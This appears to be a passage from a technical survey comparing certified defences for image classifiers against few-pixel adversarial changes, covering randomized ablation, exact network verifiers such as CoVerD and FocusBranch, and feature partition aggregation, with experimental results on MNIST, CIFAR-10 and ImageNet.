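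| Changed pixels | Accuracy under the worst change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 77.4% |

With one changed pixel, only 3.3% of the images are robust but uncertified, compared with 15.2% with two. True accuracy barely falls between the two rows, but the vote share needed for a certificate rises from 87.5% to 96.9%, and many robust images don't reach it. Lee and colleagues expected such a gap, because the certificate must allow for the worst-case base classifier.

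The gaps were even larger with a much simpler base classifier, a decision tree that predicts a property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features. The tree uses each feature at most once, so changing a feature affects only one decision. A program can then find the worst possible attack by working up from the leaves. At each decision, it tries every way of dividing the allowed changes between the left branch, the right branch and the decision itself. The general certificate's worst-case probability was lower than the exact one by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two. Knowing how the classifier works can therefore improve a guarantee considerably.

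An exhaustive search would take less computation for ablation than for noise, because a changed pixel can affect only the copies that retain it. On black-and-white MNIST with k = 45, each copy retains 45 pixels, so it has 45 possible one-pixel flips and 990 two-pixel flips. Running the base classifier on all of them for 10,000 copies takes about 10 million runs per image. The combined results could be used to estimate the vote under every one- and two-pixel attack. Any apparent success would need to be confirmed on fresh copies, since the lowest of 300,000 estimates is likely to be too low by chance. This search would measure the gap for ablation directly, though only for one and two pixels.

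### Proofs for ordinary networks

Exact verifiers analyse the weights of an ordinary network and prove that no change to a given number of pixels can alter the label it gives a particular image. Unlike randomized ablation, they don't need random copies of the image or votes.

Suppose the attacker may change five pixels. The verifier could pick five positions, allow their values to vary over the full range and check that the correct class always keeps the highest score. It has two main tools for this:

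- **Bound propagation** calculates a range for each neuron's output, layer by layer, using straight lines to approximate the network's nonlinear steps. It is fast, but the ranges can be so wide that the proof fails even though the network is robust.
- **Mixed-integer programming** describes the network exactly, with variables that record which neurons are active. Given enough time, it either completes the proof or finds an adversarial example, but it is much slower.

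There are far too many possible sets of changed pixels to check each one separately. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five and 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier program, Calzone, reduced this number. If the label is safe when a given 50 pixels may all change, it is also safe when any five of those 50 change. Calzone therefore checks a covering design, which is a collection of larger blocks of pixels chosen so that every set of five lies inside at least one block.

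A small example has seven pixels and an attacker who may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks contain all of them:

{1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}.

Seven proofs are then enough. If bound propagation fails on a block, Calzone covers that block with smaller ones and tries again. When a block contains only as many pixels as the attacker may change, Calzone uses mixed-integer programming. Larger blocks cover more sets of pixels but are harder to prove safe, so Calzone first tests random blocks of each size and uses the results to choose the fastest sequence of sizes.

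Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when the attacker could change five pixels, partly because its coverings were far from the smallest possible. Geometric constructions give much smaller coverings, such as the seven blocks above, but only for certain image sizes. Shapira and colleagues' program, CoVerD, takes a geometric covering for a larger image and deletes the surplus pixels from every block. In the example, deleting pixels 5, 6 and 7 leaves {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, plus three single pixels that cover no pairs. The four larger blocks cover all six pairs of a four-pixel image. CoVerD proved images robust 2.8 times as fast as Calzone against four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast against five, and it completed some proofs for six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

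### Tighter bounds for a few changed pixels

Calzone and CoVerD both prove more than they need to, because when they check a block of 50 pixels, they allow all 50 to change at once, although the attacker can change only five. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows how to include this limit in the bounds.

Their example has three inputs between −1 and 1, with an image at (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and an attacker who may change two inputs. One neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 for this image. Changing the first input can lower this value by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. If all three could change, the lower bound would be 3.95 − 15.95 = −12. Since the attacker may change only two, only the two largest reductions count, and the bound is 3.95 − 14.55 = −10.6. For the whole network, the older bounds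 allow a final output as low as −1, but the new ones are tight enough to prove that it is always at least 0.05.

The set of images that an L0 attacker can reach is not convex, so a blend of two reachable images may be out of reach. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, as the overlap of a box and a many-sided shape. A linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the reachable images, so adding up the largest per-pixel reductions gives the best possible bound for each linear function.

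In high dimensions, the many-sided shape alone has almost the same volume as the hull, but it gives much worse bounds because the worst cases lie in a few long, thin corners that add almost no volume. In the example, it would allow the attacker to apply the largest reduction twice, for a bound of −19.15.

Even the improved bounds rarely prove a whole image safe on their own. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested them against one changed pixel on eight networks, with 100 images each. On a fully connected MNIST network, the bounds proved 94 of the 97 robust images safe. On three convolutional MNIST networks, they proved 36 to 57 of the 93 to 95 robust images safe. They proved none safe on the largest MNIST network or on any network for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. The error in the straight-line approximations grows through the layers and eventually outweighs the gain. However, combining the bounds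 with CoVerD's smaller blocks made the hardest proofs 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

### Dividing the attacks into cases

*FocusBranch* describes a faster verifier that can also work with partial information about an attack. Each case consists of a set of pixels and a limit on how many pixels outside that set the attacker may change. For an eight-pixel image in which the attacker may change four pixels, one case might cover all attacks that change at most two pixels outside {1, 3, 7, 8}. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to this case, while an attack on 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not.

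If the bounds fail to prove a case, the program can split it by replacing the set of pixels with smaller sets from a covering design, as the earlier verifiers do. Once the set contains only pixels that the attack must change, the program can instead add one more such pixel, creating a new case for each possible choice.

Starting with only a few known pixels can save a lot of work. For a five-pixel attack on MNIST, a single proof for all attacks that include a given pixel covers about 16 billion sets of positions. The earlier verifiers always have to consider all five positions. The new verifier tests sample cases, estimates how long each starting point would take and picks the fastest. On one fully connected network, it proved 61 images safe against five changed pixels, compared with 56 when it could use only covering designs and 49 when it could only add pixels one at a time.

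| Five changed pixels | Images | Candidates | Proved by the new verifier | Proved by the best earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected networks | 600 | 421 | 367 (87.2% of candidates) | 179 (42.5%) |
| Five convolutional networks | 500 | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) |

A candidate is an image that the network labels correctly and that has no known adversarial example within the limit. The percentages therefore measure how well the verifier works, not how robust the networks are. Certified accuracy is a share of all images, and on that basis the results are 61.2% and 54.8%.

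On a server with four H100 GPUs, successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones. Each verifier had a limit of 30 minutes per image. The earlier verifier was designed for a limit of several hours, so it would have proved more images with extra time.

Much of the improvement on convolutional networks comes from processing many cases in parallel. Without parallel processing, the new verifier still completed more proofs on fully connected networks, with 292 against 197 at five and six pixels, but slightly fewer on convolutional networks, with 140 against 155.

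For each network, the experiments use proofs to find a lower limit on robustness and attacks to find an upper limit. In the table below, a range such as 47–68 means the verifier proved 47 of 100 images safe and 68 had no known adversarial example. A single number means the two limits are equal.

| MNIST network | Neurons | Correct without attack | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
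| Fully connected | 1,000 | 99 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 |
| The same, retrained against few-pixel attacks | 1,000 | 100 | 89 | 80 | 61–70 | 29–60 |
| Smaller convolutional | 3,604 | 94 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| Larger convolutional | 4,504 | 99 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 | 41–68 |

The robustness of all four networks on these images is known exactly for three changed pixels, and for the smaller convolutional network it is still known at five. By six pixels, the upper and lower limits are far apart for the other three networks. Retraining the fully connected network mainly made it easier to verify, since it more than doubled the number of proofs at six pixels but hardly changed the upper limits.

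The networks in the experiments are small. The largest has 34,688 neurons, and the verifier attempted only ten MNIST images with three changed pixels. It proved eight of the nine candidates, in an average of 13 minutes each. On CIFAR-10, it attempted ten images with three changed pixels on a network with 4,852 neurons, and proved four of the five candidates.

### Random copies or exact proofs

On MNIST, ablation and exact verification certify a similar share of images when the attacker may change four pixels. The best ablation result in the previous section was 88.5%, and the best exact result in *FocusBranch* was 87 of 100 images. Ablation has the advantage when more pixels change. With k = 40 and separate bounds for each rival label, it certifies 62.4% of images against eight pixels, while the verifier proved at most 55 of 100 images on any network against six. Faster verification could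 raise that number to at most 68, the largest number of images without a known adversarial example at six pixels on any MNIST network. The exact results use only 100 images per network, so each percentage could be off by about ten points.

On CIFAR-10, ablation certifies a larger share of images than exact verification does, even for one changed pixel. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used exact verification and found the network they tested robust on 61 of 100 images, while Jia and colleagues certified 74.6% with ablation. Much of this difference comes from the networks. Exact verification requires a small network, and the one tested labels only 70 of the 100 images correctly even without an attack. Ablation can use a deep ResNet because its proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

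| | Randomized ablation | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A vote by a network trained on ablated copies | An ordinary network, sometimes retrained to make proofs easier |
| Chance of a false certificate | At most α per image, usually 5% or 0.1% | None, if the software is correct |
| Largest scale in these experiments | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 34,688 neurons on MNIST |
| Changed pixels | Median of 8 to 10 on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet | Up to 6 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10 |
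| Network runs to classify one image | Thousands | One |
| Result when the proof fails | No information about larger attacks | An adversarial example or a timeout |

Exact verification is the better choice for someone who already has a small network and wants to know whether changing three or four pixels can fool it. The network keeps its accuracy and speed, and if the proof fails, the verifier may find an adversarial example. Ablation requires a new classifier that is less accurate and must run thousands of times for every answer, but it works on large images and networks that exact verifiers can't handle.

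Exact verifiers also can't yet close the gap between 8 and 31 pixels for the ablation classifier itself. Even with a fixed sample of 10,000 copies, a verifier would have to analyse 10,000 linked runs of the base network, which together would involve many times more neurons than the largest network in these experiments.

The certainty of an exact proof depends on the program that produces it. *FocusBranch* reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used bound-propagation library, marked some images as safe although other tools had found adversarial examples for them within the same limit. The method was sound, but the code for L0 attacks assumed that all inputs lay between 0 and 1, and some networks used inputs on a different scale.

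Attacks can expose similar mistakes in an ablation program. A tester can attack certified images within their certified radii, then classify the results using many fresh ablated copies of each. An abstention doesn't contradict the certificate, and a 5% failure probability allows an occasional false certificate. But if the classifier confidently mislabels many of these images, the program almost certainly contains an error, such as one of those listed in the section on sampling.

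## Fixed pixel partitions as an alternative

Feature partition aggregation avoids the sampling that ablation needs by using a small number of pixel sets fixed before training. Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced it in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2024). The method divides the pixels into T sets that don't overlap, trains a small network on each set, and returns the label with the most votes.

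### Counting every vote

Each pixel belongs to only one group, so a changed pixel can alter at most one vote. At worst, one network switches from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The certified radius is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

ρ = ⌊(leader's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2⌋.

Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the program subtracts one from the gap before halving it.

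With T = 60 on MNIST, each network receives 13 or 14 of the 784 pixels. Suppose 24 networks label an image "3", 16 label it "5", 12 label it "8" and the remaining 8 choose other digits. The gap is 8, so the radius is 4. Four changed pixels in four different groups could at worst produce a 20–20 tie, which goes to the lower digit, "3". A fifth changed pixel in another group could let "5" win 21 to 19.

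Hammoudeh and Lowd set all pixels outside a network's group to zero. They don't need a special null value, because each network always gets the same group of pixels and can learn which positions are empty.

For the same vote shares and the same number of pixels per network, ablation has the larger certificate. With 60 groups, an attacker can place ten changed pixels in ten different groups and affect 16.7% of the votes. Under ablation with k = 13, some copies contain two or more of the changed pixels, so only 15.5% of the copies contain any. A unanimous vote is certified against 30 changed pixels with the 60 groups and 40 with ablation. If partitions do better in practice, it must be because the votes are better or are counted in a better way.

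### Evenly spaced groups

The votes are better partly because of how the pixels are grouped. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and give each network every T-th pixel. With T = 60, the first network gets pixels 1, 61, 121 and so on, and the second gets 2, 62, 122 and so on.

Neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same colour, so spread-out pixels provide more information than clustered ones. A random group may contain clusters or have few pixels near the centre, where the object usually is. In randomized ablation, an unlucky draw affects only one copy of the image, but a network with a poor fixed group is at a disadvantage on every image.

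On CIFAR-10 with 25 networks and a plain vote, evenly spaced groups certified 53.0% of the images at 8 pixels, compared with 42.5% for random groups. The largest gain at any radius was 15.6 percentage points. With 115 networks, the largest gain was only 5.8 points, probably because the pixels in a group of nine are usually far apart even when chosen at random. Square blocks of pixels did much worse than random groups.

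The spacing has to suit the width of the image. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so with T = 32 each network would receive a single column. Hammoudeh and Lowd left the worst choices of this kind out of their detailed results. Spacing the pixels evenly can also work less well than grouping them at random at less obvious values of T. With 80 networks on MNIST, even spacing certified 68.0% of the images against one changed pixel, while random groups certified 72.2%.

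### The run-off vote

In the example with 60 networks, 20 voted for neither "3" nor "5", and their votes added nothing to the radius. A run-off uses these networks too. The first round picks the two labels with the most votes, and in the second round every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 14 of those 20 networks prefer "3" to "5". Then "3" wins the second round by 38 to 22, and eight changed pixels can't reverse the result. The attacker could also try to keep "3" out of the second round by lifting both "5" and "8" above it. Eight changed pixels could do this by moving two votes from "3" to "5" and six from "3" to "8", which would leave "3" with 16 votes and each rival with 18. Seven are never enough. If "3" would beat every other digit by at least as many votes as it beats "5", the certified radius is 7, compared with 4 under the plain vote.

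The run-off needs no retraining. It raised certified accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10.

### Results against ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared partitions with ablation at the retuned values of k, using Jia and colleagues' method to certify the ablation classifier.

| | CIFAR-10, partitions | CIFAR-10, ablation | MNIST, partitions | MNIST, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
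| Best median certified robustness | 13 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Accuracy at the best median | 62.4% | 64.7% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy at a median of 10 | 75.0% | 64.7% | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| Time to certify one image | 7.3 ms | 5.4 s | 2.9 ms | 0.68 s |

The best medians used 115 networks on CIFAR-10 and 60 on MNIST. The higher accuracies at a median of 10 used 40 networks on CIFAR-10 and 25 on MNIST. A designer can use partitions to certify more pixels, or to certify the same number with better accuracy. The ten-point accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 is more useful than the higher median, since a classifier that mislabels more than a third of unattacked pictures has few applications.

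Ablation is slower almost entirely because it needs more network runs. A run takes about 0.06 milliseconds with either method on CIFAR-10, but ablation used 100,000 copies and partitions used 115 networks. With 10,000 copies, ablation would take about half a second, but the certified radius at k = 15 would fall from 10 pixels to 9 for an image whose top two labels have 50% and 20% of the votes.

Using 1,000 copies would reduce the radius more. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports that going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the average radius by around 20%. Even with 1,000 copies, ablation would take about seven times as long as partitions.

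### How fair the comparison is

The two methods used different networks. The ResNet9 in the CIFAR-10 partitions reaches 95.4% accuracy when trained on whole pictures, compared with 93.0% for the ResNet-18 that Levine and Feizi used for ablation. On MNIST, the figures are 99.6% for the partition network and 99.1% for an ordinary convolutional network like theirs. The partition method's better networks may therefore explain part of its advantage. Ablation also had to meet a strict failure probability of 0.01%, but with 100,000 copies this lowers its estimated vote shares by less than one percentage point.

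The MNIST results let us separate some of these effects. In the table below, every network receives about 30 pixels, with T = 25 for partitions and k = 30 for ablation.

| Certified accuracy on MNIST | 4 pixels | 8 pixels | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups, plain vote | 84.0% | 57.5% | 11.3% |
| Evenly spaced groups, plain vote | 86.5% | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Evenly spaced groups, run-off | 88.7% | 71.5% | 20.3% |
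| Ablation | 82.5% | 62.3% | 36.5% |

At 8 pixels, partitions with random groups and a plain vote do worse than ablation, despite the stronger network. Using even spacing adds 8.9 percentage points and the run-off adds another 5.1, which puts partitions well ahead. At 12 pixels, ablation is ahead of all three versions, because 25 networks can certify 12 pixels only if they all agree. But with 60 networks and a run-off, partitions certify 50.5% of the images at 12 pixels, compared with 39.4% for the best ablation classifier tested.

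Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. With random groups and a plain vote, 115 networks certify 49.6% of the images at 10 pixels, just under the 50% needed to match ablation's median of 10. With evenly spaced groups and a plain vote, the best medians are 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, compared with 10 for ablation on both.

The comparison is a fair test of two complete systems, but it doesn't show that fixed groups are better than random sets in themselves. Ablation could probably use the run-off too, because changing ρ pixels shifts the share of copies on which the base classifier prefers "3" to "5" by at most Δ, and Jia and colleagues already give a condition under which a label stays in the top two.

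Ablation could also use evenly spaced groups of pixels. A designer could train a single network on all T groups and count its T votes, which would give an exact certificate for changes to the image. Testing this version would show how much of the advantage comes from using a separate network for each group.

### A stronger guarantee

The certificate for partitions has no failure probability because the program counts every vote. Sampling error also never causes the classifier to abstain, so an attacker can't force abstentions within the certified radius.

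The guarantee also covers altered training data. Each network trains only on the pixels in its own group, so an attacker who changes one pixel position in every training image still affects only one vote. A position that the attacker changes in both the training images and the test image counts once. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 41.0% of the test images against changes at any 25 positions. The attacker may change all 1.25 million pixels at those positions across the 50,000 training images.

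However, the certificate counts the different pixel positions changed across all images. An attacker who changes one pixel in each of 100 training images, at 100 different positions, exceeds 90, the largest radius that the 180 networks in that experiment can certify. The main guarantee also assumes that the training labels are correct and that training on the same data always produces the same networks.

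This kind of protection is most useful when each feature comes from a separate source. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network, where someone who controls one sensor can alter its readings in every training and test record. On a weather dataset with 128 features, the median certificate was 4 features with partitions and 1 with ablation. Partitions can also use decision trees, which often work well on tabular data, while ablation generally requires models such as neural networks.

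### The cost of training T networks

Training 115 networks for CIFAR-10 took 17.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.7 hours for an ablation classifier. Each network took about nine minutes, so with enough hardware, training them all in parallel could be faster than training an ablation classifier.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test partitions on the full ImageNet dataset. They note that earlier certified defences against altered training data also left it out because of the computation training requires. If each network received 2% of the pixels, as in Levine and Feizi's best ImageNet setting, the designer would have to train 50 networks, and even a unanimous vote would certify against only 25 changed pixels. Levine and Feizi trained one network and could certify against at most 34.

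### Patches

Both certificates also cover patches of any shape. On CIFAR-10, partitions certify 41.6% of the images against every 24-pixel rectangle, and ablation certifies 37.3%. Against a 5 by 5 square, partitions certify 41.0% and ablation certifies 36.4%.

A defence designed for a known patch shape can certify far more images. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.1% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser, an earlier defence that masks parts of the image, against one square patch covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

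Keeping scattered pixels works poorly against a patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* illustrates this with a 3 by 3 patch on an 8 by 8 image. Four scattered pixels include part of the patch with probability 0.46, but a 2 by 2 block does so with probability 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method works best when it keeps a narrow band of columns, and trying every band takes only 32 network runs. However, its protection depends on the patch's shape. Among 24-pixel rectangles, its certified accuracy ranges from 72.7% down to zero. It is zero for a patch one pixel high and 24 wide, because that patch touches most of the bands and the vote can't certify anything.

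### Newer methods

Pal and colleagues certify simple images against more changed pixels without any vote. Their classifier, Box-NN, learns labelled boxes, each of which sets an allowed range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their allowed ranges, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1. If the nearest box is at distance 40 and the nearest box with a different label is at distance 67, changing 13 pixels cannot change the label.

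Box-NN has a median certificate of 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than the partition method. On Fashion-MNIST its median is 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's version of ablation. Box-NN certifies fewer images than the other methods at small radii, and Pal and colleagues found it hard to train on more complicated images.

Partition certificates could also grow if the program examined the networks themselves. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for a related defence against changed training labels, in which each network trains on a separate part of the data.

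On MNIST, a program could test each pixel group's vote against every possible single-pixel change. There are 784 × 255, or about 200,000, such changes per image, and each requires running only the network that receives the changed pixel. At the measured speed, this would take about ten seconds per image. An attacker would need to change at least two pixels to alter any vote that survived all these tests, so the certified radius could be larger. It would cover changes to the image but not to the training data.

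*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) adds a different guarantee to classifiers that vote over random subsets of features. It reports the features that mattered most to a prediction and proves that, after a successful attack, these include at least a certain number of the altered features.

Other recent work improves measured robustness without proving a guarantee. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), the most robust network kept 55.3% accuracy on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 under a combination of attacks that could change ten pixels. That network needs only one run per image.

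### When to use each method

Partitions are the better choice for small images when the designer has the resources to train dozens of networks. They certify more pixels than ablation in the published tests and are fast enough to issue a certificate with every answer. Only partitions are worth considering if an attacker may have controlled some of the features during training.

Ablation is the better choice when training takes a lot of compute, because it needs only one network regardless of the number of votes. This matters most for large images, and L0 certificates have been measured on ImageNet only for ablation. It suits systems that can run the network thousands of times per answer and accept a small chance of a false certificate.

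If the attacker can only add a patch of known size and shape, a dedicated patch defence should certify more images than either method.
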